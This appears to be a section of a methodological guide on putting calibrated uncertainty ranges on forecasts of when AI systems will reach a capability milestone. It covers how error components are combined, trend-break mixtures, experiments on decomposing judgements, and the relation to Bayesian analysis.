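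Ord's argument is more convincing for transformative AI than for the milestone in the worked example. Much of the experts' disagreement is about whether success on self-contained tasks will change the real world, which the example's milestone doesn't require. They also disagree about whether current trends will continue, but the example already counts that uncertainty as model error. If the forecaster widened her range for the full disagreement, she would count the uncertainty about trends twice.

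Any remaining disagreement can still have a large effect. Suppose she respects a colleague who agrees with her about the milestone and the trend data but expects the wait to be twice as long. If she gives both views equal weight, the central wait becomes 967 × √2 = 1,368 days, or November 2029. The difference between the two views contributes a standard deviation of 0.69 / 2 = 0.35 on the logarithmic scale, which is more than the example's model error. Even that could be too small, because experts who rely on the same METR graph may all be wrong in the same direction.

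### The expert component of the example

The worked example treats expert error in two ways, depending on whether the forecaster has a track record.

Without one, she adds a separate range of plus or minus 30% for her remaining judgements. As a 90% range on the logarithmic scale, this means multiplying and dividing the waiting time by 1.3:

expert error: ln 1.3 / 1.645 = 0.262 / 1.645 = 0.16

On its own, the 30% error gives a range of 744 to 1,257 days, or February 2028 to July 2029. The 30% is a guess, and she may make it too small for the same reason she makes her other ranges too small.

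With a track record, she widens the interval that she has already built from the other components. Suppose her record is the one in the seed example, where her 90% intervals held the truth 60% of the time. She calculated those intervals by going 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle. On a normal curve, the central 60% extends only 0.842 standard deviations either side. So what she took for 1.645 standard deviations was really 0.842, and her true standard deviation is larger than she thought by a factor of

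1.645 / 0.842 = 1.95

She multiplies the distance from the middle of the range to each end by 1.95, again on the logarithmic scale. A range that extended by a factor of 1.5 in each direction now extends by a factor of 1.5^1.95, or about 2.2.

The factor is sensitive to the hit rate, and 20 seeds give only a rough estimate of that rate. The factor would be 1.59 at a hit rate of 70% and 2.44 at 50%. It also corrects only 90% intervals. If extreme errors are as common among hers as in Bailey's data, her 99% intervals will need a larger factor.

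She should use only one of the two treatments, since both correct for the same error. They give very different results. For the example's model error of 0.24, widening by a factor of 1.95 is equivalent to adding an independent error of 0.40, two and a half times the 0.16 from the guess. Adding 0.16 would be enough only if her 90% ranges normally contained the true value about 83% of the time.

Few of the records in this section are that good. The ecologists and health experts who used the four-step format gave 80% intervals that contained the true value 68% of the time, so their intervals would need to be widened by a factor of 1.29. At the 90% level, the factor is about 1.8 for Shlyakhter's physical measurements and about 3.8 for his energy and population projections. A factor of 1.95 therefore assumes that the forecaster judges AI dates nearly as well as physicists judge their own measurements.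 If she has no record of doing so, the plus or minus 30% is probably too narrow.

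## Combining the components into one interval

The forecaster now has standard deviations of 0.12 for data error, 0.24 for model error and 0.16 for expert error, all on the logarithmic scale. Adding them up would assume that all three errors push the date in the same direction. In practice the errors may partly cancel, and how much they cancel depends on whether they are related.

### Independent errors

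If the errors are independent, meaning that knowing one of them tells the forecaster nothing about the others, their squares add, as they did for the two parts of the data error:

total = √(0.12² + 0.24² + 0.16²) = √0.0976 = 0.31

Laboratories also combine measurement errors by the root sum of squares, a rule in the international guide JCGM (2008). For many formulas, the rule is only an approximation that works when the errors are small. JCGM notes that using a logarithmic scale avoids the approximation for products, such as the waiting time here.

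To get a 90% interval, the forecaster must also assume that the total error is normally distributed on the logarithmic scale. She divides and multiplies the 967 days by exp(1.645 × 0.31) = 1.67, which gives about 580 to 1,620 days, or September 2027 to July 2030.

Squaring the components gives the largest one most of the influence. Model error accounts for 59% of the total variance, expert error for 26% and data error for 15%. Leaving out data error would move the late end from July to May 2030, while leaving out model error would move it to October 2029. Data error has the most published evidence behind it but contributes least to the variance. Even the less favourable figure of 0.17, which assumes the starting horizon could be wrong by a factor of four, would delay the late end by only two months. Time spent on the choice of trend is likely to improve the interval more than time spent on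 data error.

### Errors that go together

The errors in the example are probably not independent. All three components rely on METR's results, and a forecaster who trusts benchmarks too much may misjudge both the measurements and the trend. A correlation coefficient r expresses how closely two errors move together, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 when they always rise and fall in step. With components a, b and c, the rule becomes

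total² = a² + b² + c² + 2(r_ab × ab + r_ac × ac + r_bc × bc)

If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the extra terms add 0.0864 to the sum of squares, 0.0976, and the total is √0.184 = 0.43. If every correlation is 1, the formula reduces to a plain sum, 0.12 + 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.52.

| Assumption | Total standard deviation | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.31 | September 2027 to July 2030 |
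| Correlation of 0.5 between each pair | 0.43 | May 2027 to June 2031 |
| Full correlation | 0.52 | March 2027 to April 2032 |
| Data and model error only, widened by 1.95 | 0.52 | March 2027 to May 2032 |

The last row is for a forecaster whose 90% intervals contained the truth on 60% of her seed questions. She leaves out the 0.16, combines the other two components to get 0.27, and multiplies that by 1.95. The result is close to the one for full correlation only by coincidence.

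JCGM uses ten 1,000-ohm resistors connected in series to show the effect of ignoring correlation. A laboratory has calibrated all ten against the same standard resistor, which may be off by 0.1 ohms (one standard deviation). Treating the ten errors as independent gives a total uncertainty of 0.32 ohms. The correct figure is 1 ohm, because any error in the standard shifts all ten values in the same direction. Time horizons that METR measured on the same tasks share errors in a similar way.

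JCGM suggests treating the shared cause as a separate component. If the same faulty thermometer affects two corrections, the laboratory lists the thermometer's error once and calculates its effect on both. An AI forecaster could do the same with the lengths of METR's long tasks, which affect both the starting horizon and the doubling time. The forecaster would then not have to choose a correlation between the two.

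When she can't name the shared cause, she has to judge the correlation. Few people can do so directly, but the analyst can ask: "If the measurements have made your date too early, how likely is it that the choice of trend has made it too early as well?" For independent errors the answer is 50%. If the two errors jointly follow a normal distribution, an answer of q implies

r = sin(π × (q − 0.5)), with the angle in radians

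An answer of two-thirds therefore means a correlation of 0.5, and three-quarters means 0.71.

As a check, the analyst can also ask the forecaster how she would change her best estimate for data error alone if the trend alone had delayed the date to January 2030, the late end of her range for model error. With a correlation of 0.5, she should move it from late September 2028 to early January 2029. If she wouldn't move it at all, she is treating the errors as independent, regardless of her earlier answer.

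Some forecasters will have no confidence in any estimate of how the components are correlated. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), written for the European Food Safety Authority, describes a method that needs no correlations, called probability bounds analysis. In its example, there is less than a 10% chance that a food contains over 10 mg of some substance per kilogram, and less than a 5% chance that people eat over 0.2 kg of the food a day. People can take in over 2 mg of the substance a day only if at least one of these limits is exceeded, so the chance that they do is below 10% + 5% = 15%, however the two quantities are related.

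In the AI example, each component has a 5% chance of exceeding its own late limit. Multiplying the three late limits gives April 2032, the late end of the interval under full correlation. So if the trend holds, the chance of a later date is at most 15%, however the errors are related. This bound is looser than the 5% chance under full correlation, but it doesn't depend on the forecaster's guess about the correlation.

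### Counting the same error twice

Double counting means including the same error twice under different names. It differs from correlation, in which distinct errors tend to occur together. JCGM warns laboratories about double counting. If the temperature of a room varies while someone repeats a measurement, the scatter of the results already includes some of the temperature's effect. The laboratory should add a separate temperature term only for the part of the effect that the scatter doesn't include.

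The example has a small overlap of this kind, because its model error includes some of the sampling error in the doubling time. If the 0.24 contains the whole of the 0.10 already counted for the slope, the forecaster can take it out by subtracting the squares:

√(0.24² − 0.10²) = 0.22

The late end of the independent case then moves from July to May 2030. She could reasonably leave this uncorrected, since the reasons to think 0.24 is too small are stronger.

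Using both treatments of expert error would be more serious. If she added the 0.16 and also widened the total by 1.95, the interval would run from January 2027 to April 2033, ending almost a year later than with widening alone.

### Lopsided ranges

The root sum of squares gives an interval that extends by the same factor in both directions, but a forecaster may believe that the error is asymmetric. For example, she might keep the early limit for model error at November 2027 but think that a slower trend could delay the date to March 2031 instead of January 2030. Her standard deviation for model error is then 0.24 on the early side and 0.40 on the late side.

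Averaging the two sides to 0.32 and using the usual rule gives July 2027 to January 2031. This makes the interval too early at both ends. Simulation avoids the problem. The method, called Monte Carlo simulation, works as follows when the errors are independent:

1. Draw a random number from a standard normal curve for each of the three components.
2. Multiply the data number by 0.12 and the expert number by 0.16. Multiply the model number by 0.24 if it is negative and by 0.40 if it is positive.
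3. Add the three results, and multiply 967 days by the exponential of the sum.
4. Repeat 100,000 times, sort the waiting times, and read off the values that 5% and 95% of them fall below.

The resulting interval is September 2027 to August 2031. The early end is the same as with symmetrical errors, and the late end is 13 months later. Benford and colleagues note that free software can run such a simulation, and sometimes a spreadsheet is enough. If the errors are correlated, the program has to draw correlated random numbers in the first step.

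### A trend that may break

None of these intervals accounts for the 15% chance that the trend breaks, which in the example means a severe slowdown with a median wait of ten years and a standard deviation of 0.6. A break is a different future with its own range of dates, so it can't be added as another term in the sum of squares. The forecaster instead needs a mixture that weights the two futures by their probabilities. She used the formula from *Probing the Improbable* to do this for a single date, the end of 2030, and now applies it to every possible waiting time.

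A simulation does this by breaking the trend with 15% probability in each run, then drawing the waiting time from the distribution for that case. With the independent errors for the unbroken trend, the 90% interval becomes September 2027 to January 2039.

Fitting one normal curve to the mixture would hide its shape. A curve with the same mean and standard deviation on the logarithmic scale gives an interval from April 2027 to October 2034, which starts five months too early and ends more than four years too early.

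The late end of the interval moves by eight and a half years when the forecaster adds the break, but the most likely dates hardly change. The late end is also very sensitive to the probability she assigns to the break.

| Chance of a break | Late end of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| None | July 2030 |
| 4% | April 2031 |
| 8% | May 2034 |
| 10% | February 2036 |
| 15% | January 2039 |

The late end of a 90% interval is the date with 5% of the probability after it. If the chance of a break in the trend is 4%, broken trends can't account for all of that 5%, even if every one of them ran past the date. Some of it must come from the unbroken trend, so the late end stays among the dates that an unbroken trend could plausibly produce. A 15% chance of a break is three times the 5% needed, so the late end falls on the date when a third of the broken trends still haven't reached the milestone, and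 the unbroken trend has almost no influence on it.

Widening therefore has little effect on the late end once the forecaster has included the break. If she uses 0.52 for the unbroken trend instead of 0.31, the interval runs from April 2027 to March 2039. The early end moves by five months and the late end by only two.

An interval is a poor summary on its own when its late end depends so heavily on one guess. The forecaster should report several percentiles, meaning dates by which the milestone has a stated probability of arriving.

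| Probability of arrival by this date | No break | 15% chance of a break |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | September 2027 | September 2027 |
| 10% | November 2027 | December 2027 |
| 50% | September 2028 | December 2028 |
| 75% | May 2029 | November 2029 |
| 90% | January 2030 | November 2033 |
| 95% | July 2030 | January 2039 |

There is a 75% chance that the milestone arrives by November 2029, and only about a 13% chance that it arrives between July 2030 and January 2039. Someone who saw only "September 2027 to January 2039" might mistake the middle of the interval, in 2033, for the most likely date. A reader who disagrees with the 15% can also see from the table which dates the disagreement affects.

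The forecaster should state the 15% next to the dates, and revise it as METR reports new time horizons.

### A milestone that may never come

Every distribution so far assumes the milestone will eventually arrive, because a normal curve on the logarithmic scale assigns no probability to "never". But a saturating curve also fits METR's data, and it would almost never reach the milestone. A permanent ban on training larger AI systems could also prevent the milestone from being reached.

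The forecaster can add "never" as a third future with its own weight. If she splits the 15% into 12% for a severe slowdown and 3% for "never", the late end of the 90% interval moves from January 2039 to December 2043. If she gives "never" 5% or more, the interval has no late end, because no date leaves less than 5% of the probability after it. She can still report the earlier percentiles and the probability of "never" separately. If she dropped the "never" cases and rescaled the rest to 100%, the interval would describe only when the milestone will arrive if it does.

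Under the example's resolution rule, the forecast may also stay open because nobody can measure the milestone, which is a different outcome from a late arrival or a "never". The forecaster's dates assume that someone can measure it, and she should publish that assumption alongside the dates.

### What to calculate and what to judge

A forecaster could keep adding futures and components indefinitely. EFSA's scientists face the same problem when they assess whether a pesticide or a new food is safe. Benford and colleagues advise them to assess the larger uncertainties separately and combine them by calculation, which they consider more reliable than combining them in one's head. The scientists can leave the smaller uncertainties for a single overall judgement at the end.

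The scientists first rank the uncertainties roughly by how large each one is and how strongly it affects the conclusion. They combine the large ones by calculation, then consider what the calculation left out. They can adjust the result by judgement, or put a separate range on the omissions and combine it with the result by calculation. When time is short, they may judge all the uncertainties together in one step, as long as they allow for the extra uncertainty this brings.

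In the AI example, the calculation should cover the choice of trend, the chance of a break and the forecaster's own error. The choice of curve that METR fits to each system's results can reasonably be left to the final judgement, since it would move the date by 8% at most. By the same standard, a forecaster short of time could leave data error to that judgement too.

Scientists may also find uncertainties that they can't quantify even roughly. Benford and colleagues require them to list these next to the result, state what they have assumed about them, and avoid calling any of them "minor" or "unlikely to matter". Anyone who can say that has some idea of the uncertainty's size and should include it in the probability. This is a useful test for the caveats in AI forecasts. A forecaster who writes that a war over Taiwan is "unlikely to change the picture" has made a probability judgement and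 should put a number on it.

The guidance makes recommendations but doesn't test whether calculation gives better intervals than overall judgement. It also can't cover uncertainties that nobody has identified. The forecaster has some protection against those if she bases her correction for expert error on a track record, because past misses include errors she hadn't thought of.

### Do such ranges deserve precise probabilities?

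Some critics would reject the whole calculation because it turns guesses into exact-looking probabilities. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, makes this objection to estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. He thinks that probability is well suited to randomness but not to ignorance, and that most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance.

Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You have firm evidence for only one star, so your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between the two represents your ignorance, which is hidden by a single probability, such as the 1/3 you might estimate from the sides you have seen. Lohn accepts that a probability distribution improves on a single number, but objects that it imposes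 a structure, such as a normal curve, that analysts can rarely justify.

To apply his terms to the worked example, suppose the forecaster has no idea what would follow a break and treats the 15% as ignorance. Her belief that the milestone will arrive by the end of 2030 is 83%, the share that comes from the unbroken trend. Its plausibility is 98%. The mixture gives a single probability of 85%, close to the lower figure, because it assumes a break would mean a severe slowdown. Reporting all three numbers would show how much the forecast depends on that assumption.

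Belief and plausibility also have problems, several of which Lohn acknowledges. Experts must still put numbers on what they don't know, and the rules for combining their judgments can give very different answers. In one of his examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Their combined belief is 0.32 if they are ignorant about the rest, but 0.03 or 0.04, depending on the rule, if they count the rest as evidence against a catastrophe. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

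Advocates of imprecise credences doubt that a forecaster can justify one exact distribution over dates, however wide. If she wavers between two values for a median and has no reason to prefer either, they say, she should report the whole range from one to the other. Forecasters have a good record mainly on questions that resolve quickly, which gives little reason to trust fine distinctions about unprecedented events decades away. These critics still allow her to rule out some dates as unreasonable. Their opponents answer that forecasters have coped fairly well as questions became less familiar, and that an explicit forecasting model makes its author's reasoning easier to examine, even if the inputs are rough.

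EFSA's scientists raised similar worries about false precision. Under the guidance, experts who find their judgements too precise should adjust them, and they may give a range for a probability, such as "less than 5%". In *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, the companion document from 2018, Benford and colleagues add that there is no single "true" uncertainty. A probability expresses what the assessors think at the time, and decision-makers need it because they have to know the relative likelihood of the possible outcomes.

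This reply justifies using probabilities, but it doesn't show that a forecaster can tell a 10% chance of a break from a 25% chance. She can check how much the difference matters by running the calculation with both. Raising the chance from 10% to 25% moves the median only from November 2028 to February 2029, but it moves the late end of the 90% interval from 2036 to 2042. The objection therefore matters mainly for the late end, which she should publish as a range if she has no reason to prefer either figure.

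## Experiments on splitting a judgement into parts

Component elicitation is a form of decomposition, the decision analysts' term for splitting a hard question into easier ones and calculating the answer from the parts. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether this gives better intervals than one direct question. They tested quantities such as shop sales and programming times, not AI dates.

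### Does splitting improve intervals?

In *The use of decomposition in probability assessments of continuous variables*, Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993) had each participant judge three quantities directly and then through two different decompositions. The distributions recombined from the parts were much better calibrated than those judged directly.

Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, found no such gain. They asked participants for five points on a probability distribution for each of a set of almanac quantities. Some participants judged the quantity directly, some judged parts using a formula when the researchers had chosen both, and some chose the parts and the formula themselves. Splitting had no significant effect on calibration or on the accuracy of the middle estimates, whether the researchers or the participants chose the parts.

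Splitting the judgement did change the direction of the errors. People who judged a quantity directly tended to guess too low, and many true values lay above their 99th percentile. People who judged the parts tended to end up too high, and many true values lay below their 1st percentile.

*Decomposed versus holistic estimates of effort required for software writing tasks* (Connolly and Dean, 1997) is closer to AI timeline forecasting, because its participants forecast durations. In two experiments, advanced programming students estimated how long they would take to complete whole software projects and the separate subtasks. Almost half of the actual times fell in the top or bottom 1% of the students' distributions, where only 2% should have fallen. Splitting the project into subtasks didn't help, nor did changing the wording, changing the order of the questions or training the students in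 estimation. A procedure that encouraged students to set generous upper and lower limits did help.

| Experiment | Quantities | Ways of asking | Effect of splitting on calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hora and colleagues | Three large quantities | Directly and through two decompositions, for every participant | Much better |
| Henrion and colleagues | Almanac quantities | Directly, through the researchers' parts, or through the participant's own parts | No significant change |
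| Connolly and Dean | Time needed for programming projects | Whole projects and their subtasks | None |

The size of the quantities may explain part of the conflict. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reports that all three of Hora's quantities, including the 1986 sales of Long's Drug Stores in Hawaii, had true values of at least eight digits. People often guess too low when a number is very large and unfamiliar. If splitting pushes estimates upwards, as it did for Henrion and colleagues, it would bring such guesses closer to the truth but make other guesses too high. This is a conjecture, but it fits both results.

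Three quantities are also a small test of calibration, with the same weakness as the temperature forecasts in Pittsburgh and Washington.

### Large numbers and small ones

MacGregor and Armstrong tested single estimates. They recruited 280 people through the University of Oregon's daily newspaper and randomly assigned them to estimate quantities directly or from parts. They measured accuracy with an error ratio, the larger of the estimate divided by the true value and the true value divided by the estimate. A ratio of 2 means that the estimate was twice or half the true value. The table gives the geometric mean error ratio for each quantity.

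| Quantity | Digits in the true value | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 1 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| US presidents | 2 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| US bank failures in a year | 4 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 7 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 8 | 7.76 | 10.96 |
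| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 8 | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 8 | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 9 | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 10 | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Splitting reduced the error for five of the six quantities with seven or more digits and increased it for three of the four smaller quantities. Among the reductions, only those for area, accidents and wheat were statistically significant on their own.

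MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain for large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but they calculated it by subtracting one error ratio from the other and taking the median. Dividing the ratios instead gives a median improvement of about four times. They also used subtraction to calculate the 458% harm they report for small quantities. By division, the median error became about 1.5 times as large. With either method, splitting the judgement helped with large quantities and hurt with small ones, but both effects are smaller than the reported figures suggest.

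Their reanalysis of two earlier studies supports the same conclusion. Splitting the judgement into parts cut the typical error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0 for six large quantities on which people disagreed widely, but raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 for five smaller quantities on which people mostly agreed.

The worst result, for Argentine immigrants, shows how a bad estimate of one part can spoil the whole answer. People had to estimate the US population, and their median error was a factor of 1.97. They also disagreed about each part as much as about the whole, so splitting had not made the question easier. The researchers could have supplied the population, as Henrion and colleagues did in their experiment.

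MacGregor and Armstrong also asked participants how likely each answer was to be within 10% of the truth. People who estimated directly expected to be that close 38.9% of the time and were 10.9% of the time. People who estimated from parts expected 32.6% and achieved 9.0%. Splitting reduced the gap between expected and actual accuracy from 28.0 to 23.6 percentage points because it made people less confident, even though slightly fewer of their answers were close.

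Henrion's participants said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole, yet their calibration did not improve. So a forecaster can't conclude that her interval will be better because she finds the component questions easier than the direct one.

### When random errors cancel

Part of any judgement is random. A forecaster who answered the same question again a month later, having learned nothing new, might give a slightly different probability. In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) derived an expression for how much of this random error remains after a judgement is split into parts, depending on the characteristics of those parts.

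The University of Illinois' page *Don Kleinmuntz* describes the kind of splitting his experiments use. The forecaster judges a probability separately for each of several background events, and the analyst combines the answers by the rules of probability. The simplest case has two possible events. Let w be the chance of one of them, and let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of the outcome under each. Then

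P = w × q₁ + (1 − w) × q₂

If the random errors in the three judgements are small and independent, with standard deviations s_w, s₁ and s₂, the error in P follows approximately from

variance of P = w² s₁² + (1 − w)² s₂² + (q₁ − q₂)² s_w²

Suppose the two events are known to be equally likely, and the forecaster's answer for each has a random error of 10 percentage points. The error in P is then 7 points, because the errors in the two answers often partly cancel. With four equally likely events, it would be 5 points. If her direct answer would also have had an error of 10 points, using four events halves the error.

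The gain from splitting disappears if the parts are twice as hard to judge as the whole, because averaging four answers with errors of 20 points still leaves an error of 10. It also disappears if the forecaster makes the same error in every answer, and it shrinks if one event is almost certain, because the average then depends mainly on one answer.

Errors in w are also a problem when the two events lead to very different outcomes. The worked example splits the chance that no AI system reaches the milestone by the end of 2030 in this way, giving 88% if the trend breaks and 0.5% if it holds. If w, the chance of a break, is off by 5 points, the answer shifts by 0.875 × 5 = 4.4 points. An error of 10 points in the 88% as well raises the total only to 4.6 points. If the forecaster's direct answer would have been off by 5 points, splitting makes it barely more reliable, although she can now see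 which guess matters.

Adding conditioning events gives a forecaster more answers to average but also more judgements to make. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) analyses how the number of events affects the precision of the forecast.

Averaging works only on random error, so it does nothing about habitual overprecision.

### Why products are less forgiving

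In most of the experiments, the parts are factors that the analyst multiplies together. If n independent factors each have an error of s on the logarithmic scale, the root sum of squares gives a total error of √n × s. If the analyst averaged them with equal weights instead, the error would be s / √n.

Splitting a quantity into three equally uncertain factors therefore reduces the error only if the error in each factor is less than 1/√3, or 58%, of the error in a direct estimate. If the three errors always go in the same direction, each must be less than a third of the error in the direct estimate.

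In MacGregor and Armstrong's example of errors that reinforce each other, two factors are each 20% too high, so their product is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). In the worked example, if the true number of doublings and the true doubling time are both 20% larger than estimated, the wait is 1,392 days instead of 967, and the milestone arrives in late November 2029. If one estimate is too small by a factor of 1.2 and the other is too large by the same factor, the errors cancel and the date doesn't change.

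In his handbook chapter *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor warns that estimates made by multiplying parts together are especially sensitive to correlated errors. He recommends splitting a judgement only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. He also suggests splitting the same problem in several ways and reconciling the results, which may reveal an error that a single split would miss.

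Correlation matters just as much for an interval. If the example's components have a correlation of 0.5 but the forecaster treats them as independent, her 90% interval will contain the truth only about 77% of the time, even if each component's range is right.

### A sceptical review and the replies

Forecasters often estimate the chance of an event that requires several steps by multiplying together the probability of each step given the earlier ones. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites several writers who argue that this method reliably gives probabilities that are too low.

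Someone who gives each of five steps a probability of 80% and multiplies them gets a total of 33%. But success at one step may be a sign that the others will succeed too. If the first step has a probability of 80% and each later step has a probability of 95% once the earlier ones have happened, the total is 65%.

The post takes its experimental evidence from a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found surprisingly few studies that compared splitting with direct forecasts. In one of them, a 1990 experiment by Edmundson, people extrapolated a series of numbers more accurately when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random variation separately. In another, forecasters did better when they estimated the effects of several simultaneous events one by one. Lawrence and colleagues also cite a warning that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are more complex or less familiar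 than the whole, or if the extra questions tire people out.

The post concludes that these studies provide little evidence about multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. They are more relevant to forecasts of AI dates, which often come from extrapolating a trend. But they are about the accuracy of forecasts and do not establish that splitting a judgement gives better-calibrated intervals.

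Readers disagreed about what to conclude from such thin evidence. One pointed out that the evidence against splitting was equally weak and suggested the present title. The poster accepted the title but still considered the conceptual arguments decent evidence against multiplying probabilities. Another reader replied that the answer has to be "it depends". Splitting helps with a question such as the mass of the Earth, but every decomposition eventually stops at parts that someone must judge directly.

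One reader of the LessWrong version, *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, suggested that any improvement from splitting a question may come from extra effort, because splitting makes people think about the question for longer. If so, an analyst could get the same benefit by asking people to spend more time on the direct question. Another reader worried that imposed parts may not match how a person naturally thinks about the problem, and may take up time the person would have spent on better parts. A third gave sports betting as an example of splitting working well, since the chance of winning a World Cup depends on the chances of winning each match.

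The post proposes an experiment that would partly answer the objection about effort. Four forecasters would spend 20 minutes on each question, and whether they split it into parts would be decided at random. Together they could make 70 forecasts in under six hours. Because both methods would get equal time, a difference between them would be harder to attribute to effort.

The controlled experiments with people are mostly decades old, but in some newer work AI systems do the splitting. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) contains a prompt in which one AI forecaster writes up to five subquestions and others answer them without seeing the main question. An analyst could use the same arrangement with human forecasters, because someone who judges one component without knowing the central date can't adjust the answer to suit it.

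### From factors to sources of error

Most of these experiments split a quantity into factors, whereas component elicitation splits the error in a forecast into its sources. Researchers have hardly tested splitting errors, and the results on splitting quantities apply to it only in part.

An AI date is a poor candidate for splitting by MacGregor and Armstrong's standard, because the waiting time in the example, 967 days, is very uncertain but not extreme. However, their rule is about best estimates, and the forecaster already gets hers from a trend.

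Sources of error are also harder to check than factors. Anyone can look up a factor such as the population of the United States after the experiment. When the milestone is reached, the forecaster learns how far off her date was, but she may never learn how much of the error came from the measurements, the trend or her own judgement. Seed questions can test her total interval, but rarely the separate ranges for each source of error.

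Combining the ranges also doesn't correct overprecision. If the forecaster's standard deviation for each of the three errors is half what it should be, their root sum of squares is also half what it should be, and her 90% interval will contain the truth only 59% of the time. Splitting helps only if she judges the separate errors better than the total.

One reason she might do so is that she can forget whole sources of error when asked directly. Suppose she thinks only about the measurements and gives the example's range for data error, 794 to 1,178 days. If the example's three components are right and independent, that 90% range has a 47% chance of containing the truth. Asking about the trend and her own judgement would remind her of the other sources. Connolly and Dean similarly attribute their students' narrow ranges to an incomplete search through the possibilities. But splitting the projects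 into subtasks did not improve those ranges, while prompting for generous limits did. The script's questions about the earliest and latest realistic dates may therefore matter more than the division into components.

The number of components could also affect the answer, much as the width of the bins does in SPIES. A forecaster who puts plus or minus 30% on every source will get a total factor of 1.58 in each direction from three independent sources and 1.80 from five, even though her knowledge of AI is the same in both cases. The analyst should fix the list of components before asking for any ranges, and split a component further only if there is separate evidence for its parts.

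A direct range is still a useful check if the forecaster gives it before she sees the components. Suppose her direct 90% range is March 2028 to June 2029, while the independent components give September 2027 to July 2030. She should look for a source of error that the direct range left out or that the components count twice. MacGregor and Armstrong describe an earlier experiment in which people with two conflicting estimates of the same quantity tended to settle on something in between. Settling on an intermediate interval would be a mistake if the narrower range had left out the chance that the trend is wrong.

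## Comparison with formal Bayesian methods

Component elicitation leaves the forecaster's judgements unchanged, while Bayesian updating revises them using the data. If the data contain no information about the judged quantities, the two methods give almost the same interval.

### When the two methods agree

Let φ be a quantity that the forecaster judges, such as how much a future chip shortage would slow AI progress. Let θ be a quantity that she estimates from data, such as the doubling time so far, and let y be the data. A Bayesian analysis gives the joint distribution

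p(θ, φ | y) = p(θ | φ, y) × p(φ | y)

In component elicitation, she takes φ from the range she judged in advance, so the last factor is p(φ) instead of p(φ | y). By Bayes' rule, p(φ | y) is proportional to p(φ) × p(y | φ), so p(φ | y) equals p(φ) if the data are equally probable for every value of φ. METR's results up to February 2026 were about as likely whether a shortage in 2028 turns out to be mild or severe, so updating on them would hardly change her range for the shortage.

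One-off events often provide little data for updating a Bayesian prior. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, give the example of a company that wants to know whether its new security system will fail. The company has no direct data until the first failure. That single observation barely changes the prior, and the company will probably then alter the system, so the old prior may no longer apply.

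Epidemiologists often have plenty of data but none on the quantity they need to judge. For example, people in a study may misreport their exposure to a hazard, and researchers can't tell how often from the answers alone. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* explains that researchers have to get such error rates from outside the data, usually from studies that check the answers against a better source. In a probabilistic bias analysis, which is the same method as component elicitation, they draw error rates at random from a judged distribution, correct the result for each draw, and report the spread of the corrected results.

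Greenland (2005), in *Multiple-bias modelling for analysis of observational data*, pointed out that such methods approximate a Bayesian analysis under some circumstances. MacLehose and Gustafson (2012), in *Is probabilistic bias analysis approximately Bayesian?*, examined this for studies that misclassify people's exposure. They found that probabilistic bias analysis and Bayesian analysis can differ substantially, but that such cases often involve unrealistic priors and are fairly easy to detect. Otherwise the two methods seemed to perform equally well.

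The simpler method can also be more transparent. In *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States*, researchers used it to estimate how many infections testing had missed. They expected that a full Bayesian analysis would still need very strong priors to determine some quantities.

The two methods can agree and both be wrong. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* applies judged ranges for selection bias to a study that linked coffee drinking to cancer. The link held up under a variety of assumptions about that bias, yet nobody had managed to replicate the original finding, possibly because the study had several biases at once. Bayesian updating that modeled only selection bias would have left out the others too.

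### The same comparison in measurement

Laboratories have long debated whether their rules for combining errors are Bayesian. Elster and Toman (2009) compared a Bayesian analysis with the Monte Carlo method in the first supplement to JCGM's guide. They assumed the laboratory knew nothing in advance about the quantity it was measuring, so they used a flat prior, which favours no value over another. The two methods gave the same result when the quantity was a linear function of its inputs, but generally not otherwise.

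The worked example nearly meets this condition, because the logarithm of the waiting time is the sum of two other logarithms. The forecaster still has to choose whether the prior is flat over the doubling time in days or over its logarithm, since it can't be flat over both. With METR's slope error of 0.10, switching between them moves the estimate of 131 days by only about a day. The choice matters more when the error is large.

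Small samples are another source of disagreement. *Comparison of recent estimators of uncertainty on the mean* (2022) describes a proposed Bayesian revision of the guide. The existing rule for the uncertainty of an average of N measurements is s / √N, where s is their standard deviation. The revision multiplies this by

√((N − 1) / (N − 3))

The formula multiplies the simple error estimate by 1.73 for four measurements and by 1.12 for eleven, the number of record-setting AI systems in METR's January data. It gives no answer for two or three measurements. The factor of 1.12 is for an average and doesn't carry over exactly to a trend line, but it suggests that a simple error estimate from so few systems could be somewhat too small.

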